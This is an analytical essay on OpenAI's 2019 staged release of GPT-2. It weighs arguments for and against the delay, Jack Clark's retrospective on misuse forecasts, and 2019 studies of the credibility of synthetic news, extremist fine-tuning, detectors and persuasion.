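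*A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, a signed essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a complaint like Brundage's but didn't discuss GPT-2. It argued that OpenAI was treating scientific uncertainty as a reason to press on, when a company that thinks its product might cause human extinction should have to show that it won't. That is a strong argument about superintelligence, but it doesn't apply to GPT-2, which at worst would have filled the internet with lies and spam.

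In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took a position between the two sides. He supported iterative deployment for the systems of the day and agreed that the effect of releasing GPT-2 was "nothing". But he argued that nobody knew this beforehand, and that critics had still demanded the full model at once. "The concerns look silly now, but that's hindsight," he wrote. He thought developers should release a model in steps to test whether it is harmless "while still being able to turn the damn thing off".

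That last remark applies better to a model on a company's own servers than to GPT-2, which nobody could turn off once people had downloaded it. Mowshowitz drew the same distinction later in the essay, where he argued that a developer can responsibly move much faster if it keeps control of the model. His larger worry was that a lab embarrassed by GPT-2 may be tempted to respond only to harm it can already observe, which will be too late if AI improves exponentially.

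(Mowshowitz quoted OpenAI's passage in a slightly different form, in which the caution is "disproportionate" and the word "initially" is missing before "didn't release the model". OpenAI seems to have edited it. Without "initially", a reader could think that the company never released GPT-2 at all.)

### When a delay pays

Arguments about the burden of proof arise because nobody knows the probability of harm. A rough calculation can at least show how high it would need to be. Let $p$ be the probability that releasing the model now would lead to serious added harm, and $H$ the size of that harm. Let $f$ be the share of the harm that a delay would prevent, and $C$ the cost of the delay. A delay is worthwhile if

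$$p \times f \times H > C$$

Delaying GPT-2 could not have prevented all of the harm, because other labs were able to build the same thing. If $p$ was 2 percent and the delay prevented 30 percent of the harm, $H$ would have to exceed $C/(0.02 \times 0.3)$, or about 167 times the cost, for the delay to be worthwhile. If the delay prevented only 3 percent, $H$ would have to exceed about 1,667 times the cost.

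| Probability of serious harm ($p$) | Share prevented by delay ($f$) | $H$ must exceed $C$ by a factor of about |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30% | 167 |
| 2% | 3% | 1,667 |
| 20% | 3% | 167 |
| 0.2% | 30% | 1,667 |

Suppose the delay cost researchers and other users $1 million. With $p$ at 2 percent and $f$ at 30 percent, the delay would be worthwhile if the harm exceeded $167 million. With $f$ at 3 percent, that threshold rises to nearly $1.7 billion. Two people can therefore agree on how dangerous GPT-2 is but disagree about the delay because one of them expects copies to appear within weeks. If someone thinks the model is ten times as dangerous as a colleague does, but the delay only a tenth as effective, the two should reach the same decision.

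The value of $f$ depends on what people do with the time gained. Suppose that abusers would use GPT-2 at a steady rate for five years, until better models replaced it. A delay of nine months would prevent 15 percent of the harm. If another group published an equivalent model after three months, the share would fall to 5 percent. But if websites used those three months to prepare, and this cut the remaining harm by a quarter, the share would rise to about 29 percent, most of it from the preparation. This is the strongest reason to take seriously OpenAI's talk of buying time for discussion, provided that the discussion led someone to act.

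Opinions on $f$ differed even in 2019. Shevlane estimates that the staged release kept a comparable model from malicious users for about four to seven months, and calls it a partial success. A commentator told MIT Technology Review that it had not been "particularly useful in this case" because the work was so easy to replicate. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company's revised framework would take rivals' releases into account. This makes sense in terms of $f$, because withholding an ability that a competitor has already released prevents very little.

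The drawbacks of a delay are also easy to underestimate. They include research that outsiders could not do and defenses they built later than they might have. Jack Clark later came to think that people who share his worries overlook another drawback, the hostility that early caution provokes. In *GPT2 five years on* he warned that those who try to raise an army to save the future also create "an army from the present that seeks to fight for its rights". If such a backlash doubles the harm a delay does, the delay has to prevent twice as much harm to be justified.

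Defenders of the delay therefore need more than the uncertainty of February 2019. Uncertainty can support a value of $p$ well above zero, but it doesn't show that waiting would help or have few downsides. Brundage and Mowshowitz argue persuasively that OpenAI couldn't rule out serious harm, but neither estimated how much of that harm the delay could have prevented.

### Could the same reasoning justify withholding anything?

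Any useful program could cause harm, and a worried person can always imagine a harm large enough to make the calculation favor delay. With $p$ at 0.1 percent and $f$ at 1 percent, the harm would have to be 100,000 times the loss from delay, but someone who imagines a stolen election or a war may think it is that large. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay on the website of Howard's company fast.ai, argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless. Demanding such a guarantee is "like trying to make a computer that can't be misused", and would block every release.

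Clark came to share some of this concern. In 2024 remarks quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, he said that people who imagine future risks don't know the scale or severity of those risks. He called it "a big problem" when people use such risks to justify policy in the present. He was writing about government regulation, and feared that governments would never give back the powers they took. OpenAI could reverse its decision far more easily than a legislature can repeal a law, so his warning applies less strongly to the delay of GPT-2.

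The calculation doesn't require a guarantee against misuse, though, and OpenAI's conduct in 2019 shows that similar reasoning can favor release. OpenAI published the smallest version of GPT-2 on the first day, even though a spammer could have used it. In May it released the second version, partly because many others could already train a model as good. Misuse was possible both times, but in May, at least, there was little to gain by waiting.

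The case for a delay also tends to weaken as the delay goes on. Suppose that after six months without visible misuse $p$ has fallen from 2 percent to 1 percent, and that copies have cut $f$ from 30 percent to 10 percent. To justify waiting further, the harm would have to be 1,000 times the loss from waiting, up from 167 times. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so $f$ may actually have fallen further. Someone who supported the delay in February could consistently want it to end by the autumn.

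People who count the speculative harms of releasing GPT-2 should also count the speculative benefits. A propagandist might use the model to swing an election, but withholding it also delays a student who might use it to build a detector for that propaganda. Counting both makes it much harder to win the argument by imagining a larger disaster.

The objection does succeed against the defense that the delay was good practice for harder cases. In The Gradient, Eric Zelikman called GPT-2 "a good toy example" and argued that researchers should build up expectations on low-stakes cases before they face harder ones. The same argument persuaded Connor Leahy, a student in Germany who had tried to replicate GPT-2 and planned to publish the result. Clark had described the possible misuses to him in some detail, but Leahy still leaned toward publishing. Then a researcher from the Machine Intelligence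 Research Institute told him that the direct effects of publishing would probably not be very bad, but that the field needed a habit of caution before it built more dangerous systems. According to Shevlane, Leahy then reversed his view completely and did not release his model.

The value of practice doesn't depend on $p$ or $f$, so a lab could use it to justify holding back a model it knew to be harmless. The first practice run may well be worth doing, but later ones teach less, and each makes the next warning easier to ignore.

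Mowshowitz thought iterative deployment was a good policy only for developers who "use it in part to figure out when to stop". The same logic applies to withholding a model, which makes sense only if the developer uses the time to find out when to release it. In February OpenAI named no finding that would lead it to publish the full GPT-2. By August it had a plan to publish and had said what might change that plan, which made its caution much easier to defend.

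## The view that OpenAI foresaw the right misuses but far too early

How much harm a delay can prevent also depends on when the harm would occur. Jack Clark, one of the seven people who signed the February announcement, came to believe that most of it occurred years later and came from much better models. By 2024 he had left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, a rival developer. In *GPT-2 five years later*, the newsletter issue that carried his essay *GPT2 five years on*, Clark reviewed the announcement to see what had come true.

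He concluded that people had used AI for all the misuses OpenAI had listed, including fake news, impersonation, abusive posts and spam, but mostly with "significantly better AI systems that came out far later". These misuses were further away than OpenAI had thought and, at least up to 2024, less significant. Producing low-grade text to make money online, which OpenAI had not listed, was probably the most disruptive use of language models.

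Clark's word "imminent" is useful because the announcement gave no dates. It suggests that the people who wrote the announcement privately expected abuse soon, as OpenAI's November 2019 report also implied. This part of Clark's essay is easy to believe because people rarely invent their own mistakes. The essay is weaker as a history of misuse, because Clark names no cases and dates none of the four abuses.

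He also says the staff were so worried about a model that wrote nonsense half the time because they had trained it in several sizes and watched it improve as it grew. When they looked at GPT-2, they also saw "all the successors to it". The warning was therefore partly about future models, although OpenAI could withhold only GPT-2.

### Why abusers were slower than OpenAI expected

According to Clark, the staff had asked themselves what "an evil OpenAI" would do with the technology. They were imagining an attacker as skilled and well funded as they were, and very few such attackers exist. Clark doubts there are many even in the technical parts of intelligence agencies.

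People without programming skills had to wait for tools they could use. In 2019, someone who wanted GPT-2 to write fake reviews had to download the weights, get the code running, fine-tune the model on real reviews and throw away the bad results. OpenAI's staff could easily picture someone doing this because they had built a review generator themselves. A seller who couldn't program would have found it simpler to pay a person to write the reviews. Clark thinks much of the annoying or disruptive use of AI grew with very simple interfaces such as ChatGPT, just as the abuse of synthetic images grew once people could make them with easy tools.

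OpenAI had already noticed this in 2019, however. That June, Clark told a committee of the US House of Representatives that tools for editing sound and images had started out expensive and complicated, and that more bad actors found uses for them as they became simpler (*Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, 2019). In November, Solaiman and colleagues, with Clark as third author, predicted that someone would eventually offer synthetic text at scale through a public service. They compared this to LOIC, a program that lets unskilled people flood a website with traffic, and called it a substantial threat but "hard to predict exactly when it might occur". So within nine months of announcing GPT-2, OpenAI had identified the main cause of the lag that Clark describes, but could not predict how long it would last.

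The lack of an easy interface also can't be the whole explanation. Solaiman and colleagues mention two websites, Talk to Transformer and Write with Transformer, that already let people try such models without programming, and hobbyists had connected GPT-2 to Discord and Reddit. If ease of use had been the only obstacle, these should have led to a good deal of abuse in 2019. ChatGPT was much easier to use than GPT-2's weights, but it also wrote much better, so we can't tell from Clark's comparison which difference mattered. Solaiman and colleagues thought it was still difficult to get convincing template messages out of a model without a lot of human supervision, which suggests that the quality of the text also held abusers back.

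Clark also criticizes OpenAI for running too few experiments to justify each item on its list. OpenAI warned that people would use the model to impersonate others but had no experiment to back this up. He thinks its study comparing synthetic news articles with real ones did help to ground the discussion, though the results came out months after the warning. In his 2019 testimony, he said OpenAI had been unsure how to gather evidence about the threat systematically.

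OpenAI could have run a simple test for at least one of the misuses it listed, impersonation. It could have fine-tuned GPT-2 on the posts of a few willing volunteers, mixed the output with their real posts, and asked their friends to pick out the fakes. If the friends had succeeded nearly every time, OpenAI could have dropped impersonation from the list or said that it expected the danger only from later models. If they had failed, the warning would have been much harder to dismiss. The test could have improved OpenAI's account of what the model could do, but not its guess about when abuse would start, because neither result would have shown how many people wanted to impersonate anyone.

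Clark's own company had more evidence of potential misuse in 2026, when it held back a model called Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* contrasts the two cases and points to thousands of vulnerabilities the newer model had found in operating systems and browsers.

The last part of the diagnosis is about motive. OpenAI was looking for malice, but Clark thinks the biggest disruption came from people with the ordinary motive of making money online. His criticism is fair but slightly overstated, since spam was on the February list, and Solaiman and colleagues included web spam tools and the pursuit of money among their concerns. However, they did not describe a publisher who fills a site with machine-written articles to collect advertising revenue, and who may not think of this as abuse at all. Such gaps can delay enforcement. In a later review of how people misused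 its language models, OpenAI acknowledged that it had been slower to act against some misuse because it had no clear policy on it.

### What credit an undated forecast deserves

"People will use language models to write spam" was almost certain to come true at some point. Suppose a forecaster thinks that the chance of an event is $h$ in each year in which it has not happened yet. The chance that it happens within $T$ years is

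$$P(T)=1-(1-h)^T$$

As $T$ grows, this approaches 1 for any $h$ above zero. Suppose one forecaster puts $h$ at 40 percent and another puts it at 5 percent. They disagree strongly about the next year, and they still disagree about the next five, where their estimates are 92 percent and 23 percent. Over fifty years both put the chance above 90 percent, so both can truthfully say that it will probably happen, but only the first has much reason to hold back a model this spring.

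An undated forecast can still earn credit for naming the right kind of event, but the credit should depend on how surprising the event was. OpenAI's list was not very surprising, because people were already writing fake news, spam and abusive posts by hand, and it took no great insight to expect them to use a machine that writes. Clark counts the benefits that OpenAI listed as having come true too. That is good evidence that OpenAI understood what language models would become able to do, but much weaker evidence that it understood the people who would abuse them.

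Clark did once give a date. On the day of the announcement, he told a reporter that the technology could be used for disinformation or propaganda if it matured, adding "I'd give it one or two years", according to MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019). This was quite a good forecast of the technology, since in 2020 OpenAI published GPT-3, which wrote far better and had over a hundred times as many parameters. But Clark said only that people "could" use it for propaganda. If he meant that they would do so on a large scale by early 2021, his own verdict of "far later" suggests he was wrong.

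OpenAI could have attached dates to its warning without knowing exactly when the abuse would come. For example, it could have put the chance of a serious wave of machine-written abuse at 10 percent by the end of 2019, 30 percent by the end of 2021 and 70 percent by the end of 2024. A quiet 2019 would then have brought a Brier score penalty of only 0.01, and readers could have seen that the company was mostly worried about later models.

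Forecasters can also say what would have to change before misuse becomes likely. In November 2019 OpenAI wrote that misuse would become more likely if the output of text generators became "more reliable and coherent". A report on propaganda, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), goes further by listing open questions, such as whether propagandists will invest in building or fine-tuning models and whether governments or industries will develop norms against using them for propaganda. These conditions don't give a date either, but people can watch for them, and a forecast can be proved wrong if they are met and no misuse follows.

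### Whether being early is a mistake

A warning that comes too early may still be useful if it is meant to give people time to prepare. Clark told MIT Technology Review in February 2019, "We're trying to get ahead of this." In August he gave the magazine a longer-term reason, which was that AI researchers would one day need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and OpenAI was creating one because there were none.

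Early preparation helps only if it lasts until the danger arrives. A flood wall built four years early will still protect a town, but withholding GPT-2 was more like evacuating the town four years early, since everyone would be home again by the time of the flood. The delay ended in November 2019, so it could not stop anyone from misusing a model that came out in 2022.

Other measures from 2019 fall in between. If the misuse comes after four years, a precaution that loses half its value each year will retain 6 percent of it, and one that loses a tenth each year will retain 66 percent. Programs that detect synthetic text seem to lose value quickly, since Solaiman and colleagues found that detectors trained on the output of smaller models did worse on the output of larger ones. Their template agreement for sharing models with outside researchers did not depend on how well GPT-2 wrote, so it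 should have lasted longer.

Being early is an error if the aim was to keep a dangerous tool from abusers, but not necessarily if it was to set an example or build something durable. In February, OpenAI gave concern about "malicious applications" as its reason for withholding the model. Preparation is also a convenient excuse, because anyone whose alarm proves false can claim to have been preparing for something later. That claim can be checked only if the developer stated in advance what should be ready and by when. Clark doesn't rely on this excuse in his essay. He worries that the staff reacted to GPT-2's "shininess and novelty".

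### Acting on a danger that nobody can date

Clark compares AI policy to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen and still go broke waiting for it. He thinks that people who understand the technology can foresee many of its misuses but are bad at predicting when they will happen. If a government restricts people because of such a forecast, it burdens them immediately to prevent a harm that may be small or many years away.

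The cost may also be permanent if, as Clark fears, governments keep whatever powers they take. He had therefore come to disagree with several ideas that were popular among people worried about AI, including licenses to develop AI systems, rules that would make it harder to release large open models, and a worldwide halt to development. His cautionary example was the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which he believes discouraged the building of reactors. (Anthropic would have had to follow many of these rules itself, so his opinion of them deserves more suspicion than his admission that he got GPT-2 wrong.)

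Clark prefers to advocate a few measures that would be good in any future, and he still defends one from the GPT-2 announcement, in which OpenAI urged governments to monitor the spread and social effects of AI more systematically and to measure the progress of its abilities. He had forgotten that the recommendation was there, but the idea was an old one of his. Clark (2018), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, had made the measurement and forecasting of AI one of three main topics before another House committee, ten months before GPT-2 was announced. In 2019 he asked Congress for a permanent government group to assess AI's progress in areas important to national security.

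Monitoring suits a danger whose timing is unknown because it is useful whether the danger comes early, late or never. If officials had been tracking how much synthetic text appeared in spam and how much skill was needed to produce it, they would have seen little reason for alarm in 2019 and could have noticed when that changed. Monitoring also lets forecasters check their predicted dates against evidence.

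But measuring a danger doesn't stop it, and by the time officials can measure the harm, it may be too late for some remedies, such as withholding weights that people have already downloaded. Clark partly concedes this, writing that if AI keeps improving as he expects, "it may be necessary to take significant regulatory actions", and he doubts that anyone has properly worked out the downsides of these. His rule works well for spam, which a society can tolerate for a year while it decides what to do, but less well for sudden or irreversible harm, and his essay doesn't say how much evidence would justify acting in that case.

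### What Clark has said since

Clark does not seem to have withdrawn this account of GPT-2, but he soon sounded less hesitant about AI in general. In March 2025, *Politico* quoted him as promising that he and Anthropic would be "more forthright" about how fast powerful AI was arriving (Willison, 2025). He expected it in late 2026 or early 2027. This forecast fits poorly with his advice of the year before, when he had said that people like him were bad at timing. But it improves on the 2019 list because it gives a date and so can be proved wrong.

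Clark continued to worry about how such beliefs affect policy. *Eschatological AI Policy*, an essay in a later issue of his newsletter, observed that many people go into AI policy because they literally believe that badly managed AI could end the world, and that this makes the work very difficult. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, from October 2025, Clark (2025) described a fear of his own, writing that something "fiendishly complex" was happening inside AI systems that nobody could fully explain or predict, and calling this "inherently very scary". This fear was about the systems themselves, whereas in 2019 he had feared what spammers and propagandists would do with them.

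In September 2026 he told NPR that slowing AI down was a "collective action problem" (Inskeep and Al-Waheidi, 2026, *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'*). In such a problem, everyone might gain if all the companies slowed down, but any company that did so alone would lose. In 2024 he had instead objected to a halt because it would give power to governments and provoke resistance.

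Critics paid more attention to who was involved than to whether those people had changed their minds. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus pointed out that Clark, Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei had all signed the GPT-2 announcement before they moved to Anthropic, and he accused the company of repeating an old routine with the press. The overlap is real, but it doesn't show that they learned nothing, since one of the three had by then published a list of what they got wrong.

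## What the 2019 tests showed about GPT-2's text

Most of the evidence on whether GPT-2's text could deceive people dates from the nine months after OpenAI announced the model. Researchers showed readers articles it had generated, trained it on extremist writing and built programs to detect its output. The results support OpenAI's belief that the text could be convincing, but they are much weaker evidence that it would do harm.

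### How credible readers found it

In July 2019 Sarah Kreps, a professor of government at Cornell University, and Miles McCain, a privacy advocate, ran a survey to see whether GPT-2's text could pass for a New York Times article. They described it in a Foreign Affairs article, which Majalla reprinted as *Not Your Father's Bots*. The survey was modeled on a propaganda campaign in which people write the opening of each false story and GPT-2 writes the rest. Kreps and McCain took the first two paragraphs of a Times article about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship and had the 355-million-parameter version, then the largest available to the public, continue it 20 times. They kept the three most convincing results.

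About 500 people read the real opening, followed either by one of these three texts or by the rest of the real article. The real article seemed credible to 83 percent of its readers, the most credible synthetic version to 72 percent, and the least credible to 58 percent. About a quarter of those who read the real article said they would share it on social media, and the figure for the least credible synthetic version did not differ significantly.

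Each group had only about 125 people, so the 11-point gap between the Times and the best synthetic version has a margin of error of about 10 points. GPT-2's text was probably less credible than the Times's, but the survey was too small to show by how much.

Kreps and McCain chose three texts out of 20, but their filter let factual errors through. According to the *Appendix* (2020) to the later academic paper, they looked for good grammar, correct facts and a story that stayed on its subject. They rejected one text that changed from a story about North Korea to a recipe for a green Easter cake. The appendix also lists two errors as examples of what they filtered out, but both are in the articles that readers saw. In one article, the congressman Ted Lieu is chairman of a committee that doesn't exist, and in another, "DPRK" (the abbreviation of North Korea's official name) stands for the initials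 of Kim Jong Un's father. Most readers in every group still found their article credible, so many of them were probably skimming.

A more serious weakness of the survey is that the opening was true. The United States had seized the ship, and a Times reporter had written the two paragraphs about it. In the campaign that Kreps and McCain imagined, the opening would contain the lie. They showed that GPT-2 could extend a true story without most readers objecting, but they didn't test whether it could make a false one believable.

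They repeated the survey with the two larger models in August and September, again choosing the texts by hand. Solaiman and colleagues report that about 75 percent of readers found these texts credible, a share statistically similar to that for the real article. Readers rated one text from the 774-million-parameter model more credible than the Times article.

In October Kreps and McCain ran a test without the human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, starting from the first sentence of the same article. A short program then deleted advertisements, invitations to subscribe and unfinished endings, but it didn't reject any stories. About 200 people per model each read a different story and rated from 1 to 4 how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain added the three ratings and converted the total to a scale from 1 to 10, where answering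 "somewhat" to all three questions gave a 7.

The average credibility score was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full GPT-2. So the typical reader found an unedited story from the full model somewhat credible. Nobody in this survey read a real article, so we can't tell how far 6.91 is below a real article's score.

The readers' comments help explain these scores. One reader pointed out that the story had the United States and North Korea fighting two long nuclear wars, and another that it had left the United States out of the UN Security Council. But many who noticed errors or missing sources explained them away because the story was plausible. Larger models made fewer factual errors, but readers cared more about whether a story was believable, and the models differed less in that respect. Several readers suspected fake news,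 but none suggested that a machine had written it, which is not surprising because few people in 2019 knew that a machine could.

### Why a small improvement favored release

The full model's text scored 6.91 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model, and the 0.19-point difference was not statistically significant. The 774-million-parameter model had scored 0.65 points higher than the next smaller one. OpenAI treated the small final gain as a reason to release the full model, because the 774-million-parameter model had been public since August and anyone could already use it to fill the web with fake stories. Withholding the full model could prevent only the extra harm from its slightly higher credibility.

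OpenAI's greater caution in August, after the survey result of 72 percent, doesn't contradict this. In August it was considering how convincing such text was at all, and in November how much more convincing the last model would make it. The November comparison is the right one for measuring added harm, but its baseline is a model OpenAI had itself released. A developer who always compares a new model with its last one could make the text much more convincing through small increases, none of which would look like a reason to stop. Ten more increases of 0.19 points, for example, would bring the average to 8.81.

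The lack of a statistically significant difference doesn't prove that the two models are equal, and Kreps and McCain expected the difference to become significant with more readers. The average score also matters less to a propagandist who picks the best stories than to a spammer who posts everything. Nineteen readers gave the full model top marks on all three questions, against 14 for the 774-million-parameter model. But a difference of five people could easily be chance, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two models when they compared the whole spread of scores. On this evidence, OpenAI was right that publishing the full GPT-2 would add little.

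### Machine-written propaganda

A Times news report is an odd stand-in for propaganda, which is often badly written. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) tested actual propaganda. The researchers built Grover, a language model, at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its largest version has the same design and size as the full GPT-2 but was trained on 120 gigabytes of news articles. The user supplies a headline, a date and the name of an outlet, and Grover writes an article to fit, which gives the user much more control than GPT-2 does.

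Zellers and colleagues collected 100 articles from known propaganda websites and had Grover write its own version of each from the same details. Three paid raters judged each article on a scale from 1 to 3. Grover's versions averaged 2.42 for trustworthiness, compared with 2.19 for the human-written propaganda, a statistically significant difference ($p = 0.01$). Grover's versions of articles from reputable news sites scored lower than the originals.

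OpenAI cited this result in August as another reason for caution. It is less alarming given that raters were asked whether the article "read like it comes from a trustworthy source". Zellers and colleagues acknowledge that this question emphasizes style, and they asked about content separately. Grover was trained on 5,000 news sites, so it probably made the propaganda sound more like an ordinary newspaper. A better style may well help a lie spread, but the human propagandists had been running their websites without it, so it can't have been essential to them.

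The test is also weak evidence about GPT-2, which OpenAI had not trained to follow a headline, but the test does show what a determined group could build. Zellers and colleagues put the cost of training their model at $25,000 and the cost of collecting the data at $10,000, less in total than Jeremy Howard had estimated for copying GPT-2.

Someone would have to fine-tune GPT-2 to make it write for a cause. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism fine-tuned it on texts from four ideologies. They used the manifestos of five terrorists, including Anders Breivik and Dylann Roof, for white supremacism, and the speeches of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, for jihadist Islamism. The anarchist collection was mostly issues of a magazine called *Green Anarchy*, and the Marxist-Leninist one included Mao's *Little Red Book* and writings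 by Lenin.

They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on each of the four collections and gave every copy the same opening, "The greatest danger facing the world today is". They then fed the last sentence of each answer back in as a new prompt, three times, and joined the pieces into about 50 long texts per model.

The researchers used vocabulary as a proxy for ideology, which they couldn't measure directly. They listed the words most distinctive of each model's output and used a program to sort the texts into topics by the words they contained. Words such as "crusader" and "mujahideen" were common in the Islamist model's output, as were "proletariat" and "bourgeoisie" in the Marxist model's. The texts mostly fell into clusters that matched the four ideologies. OpenAI summarized this as showing that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 for misuse.

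Word counts are a weak test of propaganda, because a program that shuffled the words of al-Baghdadi's speeches at random would score very well. The published samples are more informative, and their quality varies. The white supremacist model produced several lines urging the left to destroy Christianity, apparently because Breivik's manifesto describes such views in order to refute them. The anarchist sample reads like a newspaper column on income inequality. No extremists, potential recruits or ordinary readers judged the texts, though the center planned a survey of experts and laypeople.

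A year later, two of the Middlebury researchers, McGuffie and Newhouse (2020), described GPT-2's limits more frankly in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*. They wrote that fine-tuning had taken 10 to 12 hours on a modest rented computer. The resulting models were brittle. They always sounded like manifestos, and a white supremacist model could not easily be converted into an Islamist one. Half a day of computing would hardly discourage a committed extremist, but one who wanted short forum posts or friendly messages to recruits would have had to find other training texts and fine-tune the model again.

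Other researchers later ran an expert survey much like the one Middlebury had planned. *Artificial Intelligence and Extremism*, a guide from CREST, a British center for research on security threats, describes how they fine-tuned a language model on Islamic State magazines and on posts from incel forums (online communities of men who resent women for rejecting them). They then showed the output to academics who had published on the language of these groups. The experts attributed 87 percent of the fake Islamic State paragraphs to Islamic State, compared with 86 percent of the genuine ones. When the researchers warned them that some texts were synthetic, the experts were only slightly better than chance at telling which ones.

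*Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?* (Baele, Naserian and Katz, 2025) reports the full results of this survey and concludes that such texts confuse "world-leading experts". But the experts hadn't read raw output. Even the best procedure produced a lot of obvious junk, and most of the usable paragraphs needed someone who knew the group's jargon to make small corrections. The researchers found that language models mainly made such propaganda cheaper to produce rather than automating it.

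### Whether software could recognize it

If platforms could reliably detect synthetic text, it would matter less that readers could not. OpenAI's first detector, published in May 2019, was a simple program that measured how often words and word pairs occurred. In November, OpenAI published a much better one, made by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a language model designed to analyze text, not write it. The tests used equal numbers of human and synthetic texts, so guessing would have scored 50 percent.

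How well a detector does depends on how the model picks its words. The simplest method is to draw from the whole vocabulary. The top-k method, which OpenAI used for its published samples, considers only the most probable words, often 40. With nucleus sampling the number varies, because the program takes just enough of the most probable words to reach a chosen share of the total probability, such as 96 percent. Solaiman and colleagues give these accuracies for the smallest and the largest GPT-2:

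| How the model picks words | Simple detector, 124 million parameters | Simple detector, 1.5 billion | RoBERTa detector, 124 million | RoBERTa detector, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vocabulary | 88% | 74% | 97% | 94% |
| 40 most probable words | 97% | 93% | 97% | 96% |
| Nucleus sampling | not given | not given | 97% | 96% |

Larger models are harder to detect because they imitate human word choices more closely. Limiting the choice of words makes detection easier, because a limited model never uses the improbable words that people use now and then. Zellers and colleagues explain this with a program that always picks from the words that make up a share $q$ of the probability. If a person's words follow the model's probabilities, the chance that all $n$ words of a human text fall within the same limit is $q^n$. With $q$ at 0.96, this is about 44 percent for a text of 20 words,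 less than 2 percent for 100 words, and about one in 700 million for 500 words. So a long article without a single improbable word is almost certainly synthetic, but a short post without one may well be human. OpenAI's detector likewise needed about 70 words to reach 90 percent accuracy.

In an experiment that Solaiman and colleagues describe, Ippolito and colleagues found that readers had the most trouble recognizing machine-written text when it came from the top-k method, even though software detects that text most easily. Someone using GPT-2 for deception therefore had to choose between fooling readers and evading detection software.

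The accuracies in the table depend on what the detector was trained on. A RoBERTa detector trained only on top-k text from the full model caught about 99 percent of similar text, but did no better than guessing on text drawn from the whole vocabulary. The detector in the table was trained on nucleus samples and performed well on all three sampling methods. Fine-tuning GPT-2 also made its text harder to detect. When OpenAI used the original GPT-2 to detect text from a copy fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, accuracy fell to 76 percent. The Middlebury researchers also found that Grover missed most of the output of their extremist models. But it almost never mistook human writing for synthetic, so they argued that flagging even one or two in every hundred texts from the same network would be good grounds for suspicion.

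Critics of the delay had argued that defenders needed GPT-2 because a language model is the best detector of its own writing. Zellers and colleagues found this to be true of Grover, which detected its own articles 92 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the best other detectors, and they gave this as a reason to share such models. But OpenAI found that RoBERTa detected GPT-2's text better than a GPT-2 model of the same size did. If that is right, defenders needed a large amount of GPT-2's output more than they needed its weights, and OpenAI had published samples from all four versions in May.

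### Why 95 percent was not enough

OpenAI's best detector was right about 95 percent of the time, but because people write most of the posts on a real website, it could still flag more human posts than synthetic ones. Suppose that 1 percent of 10,000 posts are synthetic and that the detector misclassifies 5 percent of each kind. It would flag 95 of the 100 synthetic posts and 495 of the 9,900 human ones. Only 16 percent of the 590 flagged posts would be synthetic, so a site that deleted them all would remove about five human posts for every synthetic one.

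In general, if a share $b$ of posts is synthetic and the detector has an error rate $e$ each way, the share of its flags that are correct is

$$\frac{(1-e)\,b}{(1-e)\,b+e\,(1-b)}$$

In the laboratory, $b$ was 50 percent, and 95 percent of the flags would have been correct. The next table shows what happens when $b$ is 1 percent.

| Accuracy each way | Synthetic posts flagged (of 100) | Human posts flagged (of 9,900) | Flags that are correct |
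|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 99% | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 99.9% | 100 | 10 | 91% |
| 99.99% | 100 | 1 | 99% |

This is why OpenAI thought a detector in actual use would need to be 99.9 to 99.99 percent accurate. It recommended combining detectors with human judgment and with metadata (information about a post other than its text), which spam filters already used.

A platform can also judge accounts instead of single posts. Out of 100 posts from one account, the same detector should flag about five if a person wrote them and about 95 if a machine did, so the two are easy to tell apart. This works only if the errors are spread fairly evenly across accounts. Some people write in a way that a detector repeatedly mistakes for a machine's, and this method would wrongly flag their accounts.

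Both detectors and language models have improved since. In 2023 OpenAI withdrew a newer detector after about six months because it was too inaccurate. In 2025 and 2026 the best commercial detectors work well on long, unedited passages but still make many errors on short posts and paraphrased text. Developers can also build a model to watermark its text with a hidden pattern of word choices, but people who have the weights can usually remove the watermark.

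### Credible text and actual harm

Readers who find an article credible may still not change their minds or act differently. In *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020) tested whether synthetic news stories changed readers' minds. They used the full GPT-2 to continue the opening sentences of three stories about immigration, from the left-leaning Huffington Post, the Associated Press and the right-leaning Fox News. Each participant read either an original story or a synthetic version, sometimes with a warning that the synthetic version might be false or AI-generated.

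Democrats and Republicans each found the story from their own side more credible. But no version changed their opinions on how much immigration there should be or their support for a wall on the Mexican border. Kreps and colleagues concluded that sounding credible "is not equivalent to persuasion or manipulation", at least on the subjects they studied.

Brundage worked at OpenAI, which had published the model by then and stood to benefit if it proved harmless. That is a reason for some caution, although Kreps paid for the research herself and the authors made their data public. The choice of subject is a bigger limitation, because most Americans already had firm views on immigration and one article was unlikely to shift them, whether a person or GPT-2 wrote it. A false story about an unfamiliar candidate a week before a local election might do more. Researchers have since run persuasion studies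 with stronger models, but those can't show what GPT-2 would have done in 2019.

Kreps and McCain didn't think the result settled the matter. In *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, published by Brookings, they argued that Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran fake American accounts during the 2016 election, had wanted to entrench people's views, not change them. They also worried that a flood of synthetic news would make citizens stop listening altogether. Both dangers are plausible, but a survey of opinions after a single article would miss them, so the surveys provide no evidence for either.

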